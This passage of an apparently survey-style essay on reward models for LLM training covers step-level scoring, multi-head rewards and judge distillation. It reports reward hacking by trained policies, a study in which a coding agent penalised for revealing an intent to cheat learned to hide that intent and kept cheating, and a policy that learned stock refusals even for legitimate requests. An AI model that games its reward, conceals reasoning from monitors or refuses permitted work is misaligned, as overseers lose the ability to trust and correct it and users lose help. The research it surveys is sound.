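This success weakens one of the original arguments for step scores. Setlur and colleagues say that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, and a progress reward can reinforce those steps. Like a Monte Carlo label, it would not mark "take 4 from both sides" as wrong. That may be fine for a team that wants better answers, but a team that wants better explanations needs labels for whether each step is sound.

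### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Two recent methods do without step labels altogether. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model as the reward model and compares it with a frozen reference copy:

score of a response = β × log (probability under the reward model / probability under the reference)

Here β is a constant. Training raises this score for responses with right answers and lowers it for the rest. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score splits into one for each token without anyone labeling steps. Because the method needs only outcome labels, a team can keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest rollouts, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a persistent weakness in the reward model.

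The token scores don't seem to locate errors well. Fan and colleagues report a ProcessBench score of 34.5 for EurusPRM, a model from the same line of work, after training only on outcome labels. PRIME may still be a useful training method, since a reward can improve a policy on average without identifying the first wrong step.

Fan and colleagues' method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), trains a generative reward model. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in words, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, however it marked the steps. GRPO then reinforces the whole output. A model that checks the steps carefully should judge the answer correctly more often, so training on the final prediction should also improve the checking.

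They support this with a bound from information theory. In words, it says:

information about the steps in the model's reasoning ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to errors in the verdict − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known

The last term is small in maths, where knowing which steps are valid almost determines whether the answer is right. It is larger for agents, because an agent can fail by missing a crucial action even when every action it takes is reasonable.

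With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, ahead of every trained PRM in the comparison. On a similar test with agents, it raised the model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. The written reasoning seems essential, because a version of another Qwen model that reasoned before labelling gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, while a version that gave only labels gained 0.7.

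The gain was much smaller in best-of-8 selection, where TIPS raised the untrained Qwen model's average on five maths benchmarks from 72.8% to 73.3%. During training, an older Qwen model got steadily better at predicting outcomes, but its scores for individual steps improved at first and then deteriorated, apparently because it had found a way to predict failure without locating the error. A team with no step labels might not notice this decline, though Fan and colleagues suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses begin to shorten.

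### When the policy exploits the step scores

DeepSeek left PRMs out of R1's reasoning training partly because it feared reward hacking, and *VeriGate* contains some of the best evidence that this fear is reasonable. The drop from 71% to 31% on grade-school maths, described in the previous section, comes from this study. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied a PRM's step scores into one reward per response and stopped using the checker. A policy trained this way averaged 0.51 under the PRM it had trained against, but only 0.03 under a different PRM. One response had neatly numbered steps but a basic reasoning error. The damage depended on the policy, however. A seven-billion-parameter model trained the same way fell only from 92.3% to 92.0% on the same benchmark.

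Agrawal and colleagues respond by using the PRM only when the checker marks every answer in a group wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. In an all-wrong group, each step receives the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps in that response. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from these sums and divides by their standard deviation.

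Suppose one failed attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first attempt and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. Normalizing these six sums together gives advantages of +1.97, +0.45 and −0.90 for the first and −0.06, −0.56 and −0.90 for the second. The policy learns to repeat the good opening of the first attempt, although neither attempt reached the right answer.

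Subtracting the mean gives some protection against reward hacking. If every rollout adopts a stock phrase that raises all the sums equally, the advantages don't change. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any uniform shift or rescaling, but a trick that only some rollouts use would still raise their advantages. Padding might too, because if the PRM's scores are always positive, an extra step adds to the sum for every step before it.

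The accuracy gains are small in absolute terms. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for a small policy and 12% for a larger one, but these are averages of relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 points for the small policy, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and by about 1.6 points for the larger one. Much of the larger policy's 12% comes from AIME, where it went from 6.67% to 10%, the equivalent of one more problem in a set of 30. Most of the improvement came from the gate. When Agrawal and colleagues added it to the multiplied reward that had collapsed, the small policy's average recovered from 10.0% to 26.7%. Dr. GRPO, the variant without the standard deviation, reached 26.6% with no PRM. The gate clearly prevented the collapse, but there is little evidence that step scores then add much.

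### Grading a model's private reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and users may never see it. Whether developers should score that reasoning is a separate dispute, and both sides cite safety in their arguments.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. An outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, which a model may learn to exploit. In their experiments, the PRM also chose better answers than the ORM, so the safer method did not reduce performance. OpenAI cautioned in its post about the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that nobody knew how far this result would extend beyond maths.

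Uesato and colleagues also argue that scoring each step can discourage tampering. An assistant trained to maximise a user's overall satisfaction might learn to steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in the user's preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

One objection is that scoring the reasoning could make it less reliable for developers who read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a policy can raise its reward by behaving better or by leaving the bad reasoning out, and the grader may not be able to tell which has happened. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a coding agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to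 cheat. The agent learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. OpenAI researchers made the case for endorsed reasoning in 2023, but the company now states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought in reinforcement learning.

The effect of grading written steps depends largely on whether those steps produce the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps don't have to match the model's internal reasoning. If a policy can't finish a long calculation without writing it out, grading the steps shapes the method it uses, but if it could have reached the answer anyway, grading may only improve the presentation. What the grader looks for probably matters too. A PRM that checks algebra gives a policy less reason to conceal anything than a grader that looks for bad intentions, though it could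 still discourage the policy from showing false starts and admitting guesses, which would be useful to a monitor.

Ungraded reasoning isn't always readable either, as R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese showed. For a tutor, one compromise is to have a PRM score only the steps of the finished explanation, which is all the pupil sees, and leave the private reasoning ungraded. But the same weights produce both, so scoring the explanation may still put some pressure on the reasoning.

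## The case for scoring several qualities separately

A tutor's explanation can be accurate but unclear, or clear but discouraging. Suppose a labeller reads two explanations of how to solve 5x − 4 = 2x + 8 and prefers the second. The label doesn't record whether the second was clearer, kinder or just longer. A reward model trained on thousands of these labels has to infer what the preferred explanations had in common, and if they were often longer, it may learn to reward length.

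Separate ratings also let a team change its priorities without collecting new data. If the team later decides that clarity should count for more than encouragement, it can keep the ratings and change only the weights. With overall comparisons, it would have to collect new ones, because each old comparison reflects the labeller's own, unrecorded balance between the two qualities.

Preference labels also discard detail, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads and learns directly from the ratings.

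### One network, several heads

A multi-head reward model starts from a language model without its final layer, the one that predicts the next token. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces a long list of numbers that summarises them. Each head has one weight for every number in the list, and its score is the weighted sum:

score for quality j = w_j · f(prompt, response)

Here f is the shared summary and w_j holds the weights of head j. Training minimises the squared error on the ratings, summed over all heads. Nearly all the computation in scoring happens in the shared network, so an extra head adds almost none.

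The ratings are harder to obtain. *HelpSteer* (2023), from Nvidia, supplied 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on the same five qualities and discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five heads, trained on this data, scored 88.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1.

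ArmoRM took its ratings from eight datasets. Its developers froze a network that had already learned from preferences and fitted only the 19 heads, by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, also freezes the language model but replaces each linear head with a small Transformer that reads the last 50 tokens. This worked better than a simpler head, and the heads take only about 300 MB of GPU memory.

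Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used three separate reward models instead of heads. Annotators marked the errors in long answers to factual questions, and each model was trained on one kind of error. The first scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the second the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy on the weighted sum of these scores. It did better on all three kinds of error than a policy trained on preferences between whole answers. Some of that gain may have come from scoring smaller pieces of text, though. In a separate experiment that scored only toxicity, scoring sentences instead of whole responses cut the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081.

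### Turning several scores into one

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted average. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety:

score of A = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

score of B = 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w

At a helpfulness weight of 0.7, A wins by 0.78 to 0.69. At 0.4, B wins by 0.78 to 0.66. If w is the helpfulness weight, the scores are equal when 0.7w = 0.4, so the ranking flips at about w = 0.57. A still wins if the weight drops from 0.7 to 0.6, but a further drop to 0.55 puts B ahead.

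*HelpSteer2* weights helpfulness at 0.65, correctness at 0.8 and coherence at 0.45, and leaves out complexity and verbosity. These weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. They are a reasonable default, but they are fitted to a benchmark rather than to the priorities of any particular product.

A weighted average can also miss a good compromise. Response C, with 0.74 for helpfulness and 0.68 for safety, is safer than A and more helpful than B, yet it loses at every weight. It comes closest at a weight of 0.57, where it scores 0.71 and the other two score 0.73. C wins if the team instead sets a threshold, requiring a safety score of at least 0.6, and then takes the most helpful response that meets it.

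Thresholds only make sense when a score means the same thing for every prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that heads trained on ratings from 0 to 4 typically produce scores in that range, so a team can require a score of at least 3. The paper's best Bradley-Terry model scored RewardBench responses between −33.50 and 2.65, a range with no natural threshold.

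Fixed weights apply the same trade-off to every request, which is too rigid for a general assistant. ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, a small model that reads the prompt and sets non-negative weights that add up to 1. It can put most of the weight on safety when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and on helpfulness when the prompt is a maths problem. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs and kept the rest of the model frozen. On a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it reused. ArmoRM was also trained on a lot of extra data, so the heads and the gate may not account for all of the improvement.

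Gating brings back part of the original problem. The gate learns its weights from preference pairs, so the labellers' balance between qualities is in the model again. A team that wants a different balance has to override or retrain the gate, although it can at least see the weights.

### What a team can retune cheaply

If a system stores the head scores of its candidate responses, a team can change how best-of-N selection trades off qualities without new labels or training. It only has to recalculate the weighted averages and select the highest-scoring responses. The team can also use stored scores to select training data. For example, it could keep every response with at least 3 for correctness and at most 2 for verbosity, then change those thresholds and filter again.

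Changing the trade-off in a trained policy requires a new training run, because the reward weights influenced every update, but it doesn't require new labels. Wu and colleagues trained policies with different weights on their three reward models and got distinctly different behaviour.

Even a new training run may not produce the trade-off the team asked for. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on the length reward changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than one percentage point. That share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, so the policy learned brevity first at almost any weight.

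Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers than by changing its weight. With this condition, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any of this training, the model had scored 55.4% with 85.6% of its answers overlong, so the conditioned reward shortened the answers without sacrificing accuracy. Changing the weights also had a steadier effect once the condition was in place. Both rewards came from rules rather than learned heads, but the same thing could happen with learned heads whenever one is much easier to satisfy than another.

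Developers can partly avoid retraining by making the trade-off an input to the policy. In SteerLM, the method for which Nvidia built HelpSteer, a reward model rates every response in a training set, and the policy learns to write each response given the prompt and those ratings. A user can then ask for high correctness and low verbosity. *HelpSteer* reports that users could adjust the verbosity and complexity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way.

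*HelpSteer2* describes a second version, which trains the policy towards a target derived from Bayes' rule:

P(response | ratings, prompt) ∝ P(ratings | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The first factor on the right comes from the reward model and the second from an ordinary fine-tuned language model. A response is therefore likely if the language model might have written it anyway and the heads would give it the requested ratings. The resulting policy scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, compared with 8.13 for a policy trained with PPO. On Arena Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored slightly lower than the PPO policy, 39.1 against 39.9. These scores suggest that conditioning does little harm to quality, but they aren't evidence that the policy follows other requests accurately, because the developers tested only one combination of requested ratings.

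A conditioned policy can only respond to the qualities it was trained on, and it will probably be unreliable for combinations that were rare in its data. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) objects more broadly that multi-objective reward models need extensive training tailored to specific goals. It proposes retrieving a few relevant examples at inference time, so that any language model can score a response on an attribute the user has just defined. Writing a rubric for each prompt gives similar freedom to choose attributes, but both approaches take more compute to run than a fixed set of heads.

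### Correlated heads and noisy ratings

Separate heads are useful only if the qualities vary somewhat independently. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so either rating accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other, and shifting weight between those two heads will hardly change a ranking. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so a team can change rankings by adjusting the weight on that head.

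The extra heads don't seem to make the reward model more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five qualities scored 92.4. The gap is small, and the five-head model did slightly better at telling good responses from excellent ones. But a team that will never look at the individual scores or change how they are weighted has little reason to collect the other four ratings.

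Length causes a particular kind of correlation. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads rose with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would favour long answers. They corrected each head before combining:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each head so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but the adjustment ignores why a response is long, so a proof that needs twenty lines gets the same kind of penalty as a padded one.

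People also apply a five-point scale less consistently than they compare two responses. Nvidia's annotators did both for the same responses, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With outliers removed, agreement was 0.84 for preferences, 0.79 for helpfulness ratings and only 0.43 for coherence and complexity ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

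Wu and colleagues found the opposite. Their annotators agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better overall, probably because the researchers asked a more concrete question. Whether a sentence contains a false claim has a more definite answer than whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence. A team that wants separate scores may therefore get cleaner labels by asking about specific faults.

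Noisier labels don't necessarily produce a worse reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares models trained on helpfulness ratings and on preferences for the same responses. The best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7, about the same as the 93.0 from helpfulness ratings. That preference model gave more weight to pairs where annotators had a strong preference. Training on ratings first and then on preferences reached 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain different information.

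### Adding rewards without losing the signal

The weights a team assigns to different scores may not match their influence on training, which also depends on how much each score varies. Suppose that, across a group of responses, accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, encouragement scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, encouragement accounts for 99% of the variance in the sum. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises its share from 1% to only 4%. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that turns symbolic music into programs, warns of this problem in GRPO, which normalises the rewards only after adding them up.

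Adding the scores first also hides which quality earned the reward. Suppose the policy writes four explanations for the pupil, and two pass-or-fail rewards check them, one for whether each explanation is clear and the other for whether it is encouraging.

| Explanation | Clear | Encouraging | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
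| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The first three explanations have the same total, so ordinary GRPO can't distinguish them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that this holds for any number of rewards, including continuous ones. GRPO also discards the size of the difference in reward when a group has only two responses. If one response earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap.

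The last column of the table follows group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues proposed. GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward within the group, multiplies each advantage by its weight, and adds the results. It then normalises across the whole batch, which stops the advantages from growing as a team adds more rewards. The table leaves out this last step.

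GDPO doesn't recover the signal in every case. When three responses each earn exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues give this example but claim that their method would still produce a signal.

The method also changes the trade-off by giving rare successes more weight, which a team might not expect. If a share p of the group passes a test, the gap in advantage between passing and failing is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is 2 when half the group passes and 4.1 when one response in sixteen does, so a rare success counts for about twice as much. The extra weight may be desirable when the rare quality is the hard one, but with learned heads it can also magnify noise, as in ordinary GRPO.

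In practice, the gains have been real but uneven. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to call software tools, rewarding correctness and format, and averaged the results of five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they dropped the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

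A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on the AIME maths test before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO shortened the model's answers without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused. On coding problems with three rewards, programs from models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those from GDPO-trained models had fewer bugs.

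Other groups adopted the method within months. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

### Training on preferences and ratings together

Separate scores might also make reward hacking harder, because a trick that raises one head's score may lower another's. *Pragma-VL* (2026) offers some support. It trained an image-and-text model against several reward models. With a single-head reward, the policy learned to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and its scores fell far below their starting point. Parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness avoided this. A version that passed the two scores through a separately trained third head brought only marginal gains. However, the single-head model may have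 been a bad reward model, so this isn't strong evidence against single scores in general.

The most detailed test came in July 2025. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two sets of heads to one network. One head learns from preference pairs and the others learn from ratings, so the loss has two parts:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + sum over qualities of (score − rating)²

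The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts, so a team can combine a large preference dataset with a small set of ratings. The team can then score a response with the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or both. The table gives RewardBench scores for each type of head trained alone and jointly. Runs with 40,000 pairs used ratings from HelpSteer2, and runs with 400,000 used GPT-generated ratings from UltraFeedback.

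| Base model and preference pairs | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute heads, alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in every case, but some of the gain could be because the joint model saw more data than either model it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this in a smaller experiment, where they created the preference pairs from the ratings themselves, so joint training added no new labels. The attribute heads still improved by 5.5 points with HelpSteer2 and 6.3 with UltraFeedback, though from starting scores close to chance.

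The claim that a 7B model outperforms a 70B one needs more caution. The 7B model scored 89.0 and the 70B model 88.8, and the smaller model was trained on 40,000 preference pairs in addition to the HelpSteer2 ratings that both used. It is more impressive that an 8B version matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 after training on about a sixteenth as much data.

Joint training seems to help the attribute heads partly by reducing noise in the ones that measure style. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of responses written in the same style, whose complexity scores should barely differ. When the heads were trained on ratings alone, the difference in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, larger than the 0.83 for helpfulness. Joint training reduced these variances to 0.11 and 0.62, so random differences in style were much less likely to decide which response won.

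Zhang and colleagues measured reward hacking by training policies against each reward model and scoring the results with a separate 7B model, which stood in for human judgment. When a policy trained against an ordinary preference model, the reward from that model kept rising while the separate score rose slowly and then fell. When a policy trained against the jointly trained model, both scores kept rising. The results were similar for best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples. Much of the benefit remained when training and test prompts came from different datasets, although with the stronger Mistral model the ordinary preference model showed no clear hacking in that setting either.

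Attribute scores suggest that training against the ordinary preference model made the policy's answers more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. Training against the joint model raised all five scores. GPT-4o, judging on 500 prompts, preferred the policy from the joint model 75.7% of the time when the reward models had trained on 40,000 pairs, and 71.3% of the time when they had trained on 400,000.

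Two details weaken these results. The attribute scores came from the joint model's own heads, and the separate scorer was also a learned model, so a policy could have found weaknesses that they all shared. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the reference policy to zero, which makes hacking easier to provoke than in a typical run. The advantage of joint training might be smaller with the penalty.

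The preference head alone protected against hacking about as well as the average of all the heads. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The guarantee is loose because it subtracts a constant that the proof doesn't show to be small. A simpler explanation is that training on the ratings led the shared network to represent correctness and length separately, and the preference head used that better representation.

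A team can benefit from attribute ratings even if it trains the policy on a single score. It can use the preference head as the reward and keep the other heads for filtering data and checking which qualities change during training.

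## The case for distilling a judge into a reward model

A strong language model can rate responses in place of people. It can apply an annotator's written instructions in seconds and switch to a new standard as soon as someone writes one. For the pupil's tutor, the standard might require every instruction to be safe to follow literally and encouragement not to turn into flattery. A judge can make a reasonable attempt at assessing these qualities, which no checker can test for.

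The obstacle to using a judge directly is the number of rewards a training run needs. The DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier needed about 5.3 million. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that a typical 2026 judge takes about three seconds per comparison, mostly because it writes an explanation. At the paper's median price, 5.3 million comparisons would cost about $8,000. A large laboratory can afford that, but it would pay again for every run, and each training step would have to wait for the judge. With distillation, the judge only has to label perhaps 20,000 pairs of responses, which are used to train a small model that scores the rollouts instead.

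### From a written standard to a trained model

A team first writes the standard into a prompt and samples responses for the judge to compare. The prompt affects how often the judge agrees with people, and a longer one isn't always better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured this agreement by having Google's PaLM 2 choose between pairs of summaries. A bare question gave 76.1% agreement, and detailed instructions with a request to reason first gave 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions alone cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

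The judge then compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Lee and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave to each choice and averaged the two results. If the judge gives explanation A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label for the pair, q, is 0.65. A judge that gave 0.8 to whichever explanation came first would produce a label of 0.5, so its position bias would cancel out.

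The small model trains on these soft labels with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals q. If q is 0.65, the two scores should differ by log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Training on a hard label of "A is better" would keep pushing the scores apart, however unsure the judge was.

Judges are also inconsistent. When Lukassen and colleagues sent five 2026 judges the same everyday prompts again, 2% to 9% of the verdicts changed. Averaging several verdicts should reduce this noise, but it can also lower agreement with people, as it did when Lee and colleagues sampled several written rationales per pair and averaged the resulting labels. A team should therefore test whether repeats help before paying for them.

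Labels are least reliable for pairs of nearly equal quality, where position bias is strongest according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A team may want to drop pairs whose averaged label is near 0.5, but the reward model then gets little training on the fine distinctions it has to make when a policy's rollouts all resemble each other. Soft labels are a milder remedy, since a label of 0.5 only trains the model to give both responses equal scores.

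Balancing length means choosing pairs so that the longer response wins about half the time. This carries a risk because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which length balancing weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. Balancing also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

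After training, the team compares both the judge and the small model with human labels held out from both. The judge's agreement with those labels shows whether the standard and the prompt work, and any further drop in the small model's agreement comes from distillation. With 500 pairs and agreement of around 75%, the margin of error is about four points either way.

### Labels from models instead of people

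Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own responses. In a second phase, a model compared pairs of responses, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the verdicts to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy at least as harmless as one trained on human harmlessness labels.

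The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee and colleagues compared it with RLHF by training the same small policy on each kind of label, and estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *UltraFeedback* (2023) then made a large set of AI labels public. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes how four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated all 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraRM, a reward model trained on these ratings and other public data, matched human labels 71.0% of the time on average across four datasets.

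These early projects also showed that much depends on the judge. In *RLCD* (2023), labels from a seven-billion-parameter judge agreed poorly with people and produced poor policies, while a 30-billion-parameter judge was good enough to be useful. Lee and colleagues found that agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% with the smallest. Yet human raters preferred the policy trained on the smallest model's labels to the untrained one 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest model's labels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Noisy verdicts can still improve a policy, as can a checker that makes random errors.

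### Distilling rubrics, programs and written judgments

The early models compressed everything into one score. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues instead distilled the ability to apply a rubric. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model mark each criterion as met or not met for both responses in a preference pair. They then kept only the assessments that agreed with the known preference, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The smaller model's accuracy on 1,500 new pairs from the same dataset rose from 86.3% to 93.2%, with a pool of about 2,000 training examples.

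The reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the small model judges a response to meet. Hard rules count for two points each, and general principles such as completeness count for one. If the pupil's explanation meets both of two hard rules but only one of three principles, it scores (4 + 1) / (4 + 3) = 0.71. The accuracy figures show that the small model applies rubrics well, but not whether it would train a policy as well as the larger judge.

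In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), Huang, Qiu and Sala distilled a judge into computer programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python functions that score a response on features such as whether it stays on topic or breaks off early. The researchers kept the functions that did best on a small validation set, and used a statistical model to weight their votes according to how they agreed and disagreed. They used the weighted votes to label 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, then trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels.

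| Dataset | Source of labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2 |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6 |

The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's and raised RewardBench scores by 3.60 and 4.05 points. GPT-4 is an old and expensive judge, though, and at the median 2026 price the judge's labels would cost roughly $30. All four models were also weak, since random guessing scores about 50 on RewardBench. The programs' labels lowered accuracy on the original datasets, but the test labels there probably came from GPT-4, which would favour the models trained on its labels. Programs built on surface features would be unlikely to detect that "take 4 from both sides" is the wrong instruction.

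A third approach trains a small judge that still writes its assessments. Copying a teacher's finished assessments has a weakness, which is that the student never learns what to do after a mistake of its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the assessment and the teacher grades every token of it:

signal for a token = log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

Suppose the student writes "The second instruction is" and then "correct". The student assigned "correct" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, so the signal is −1.61 and the student becomes less likely to write it. If the student had written "misleading" instead, with probabilities of 0.2 from the student and 0.6 from the teacher, the signal would have been +1.10.

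*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to combine three specialist judges, for maths, code and safety, into one. The specialists had the same seven-billion-parameter base as the student, so the aim was to merge skills rather than to replace a large judge with a smaller one. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on hard pairs, the combined student reached 73.1%, compared with 69.0% for a model trained on all three subjects at once and 75.4% for the specialists in their own subjects. Su and colleagues also gave the specialists written criteria that the student never saw, which raised the student's accuracy by 1.7 points but lengthened its average assessment from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. At that length, assessing 5.3 million rollouts would take about 23 billion tokens.

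### What distillation loses

The most obvious loss is the written rationale. When a scalar model gives the pupil's explanation 5.2 out of ten, nobody can tell whether it penalised the misleading instruction or the brevity. The rationale is also useful for training. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, compared judges trained only on the correct verdict with judges trained on annotators' one- or two-sentence reasons. The judges trained on reasons did 2 to 9 percentage points better on subjective categories, but not on objective ones such as maths. In one example, a judge was about to assess a story for originality, but the annotator had cared whether its details were verifiable.

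A scalar model also fixes the standard at the time of labelling. If the team decides that explanations should be shorter, it can change a judge's prompt in a minute, but a distilled model needs new labels and retraining. A rubric verifier avoids much of this relabelling and retraining because it takes the criteria as input along with the response. Program judges are also easy to edit, but any reward model trained on their old labels would have to be retrained.

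The third loss is accuracy on unfamiliar responses. The reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored 97.2% on new pairs from the dataset they had learned from, but 52.2 on RewardBench. Accuracy can also fall as training changes the policy, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Written assessments don't remove the problem. Su and colleagues' student beat the jointly trained model on one test of creative writing but lost to it on another, 65.0% to 67.7%.

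Judge labels make staleness easier to fix because a judge can label a new batch of rollouts for retraining much faster than human annotators.

### What distillation passes on

The small model also learns the judge's biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges, when given pairs of answers, chose the more structured one 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. It traced these preferences to patterns in training data. Further training on examples designed to break the patterns reduced the average skew by only 10.6%.

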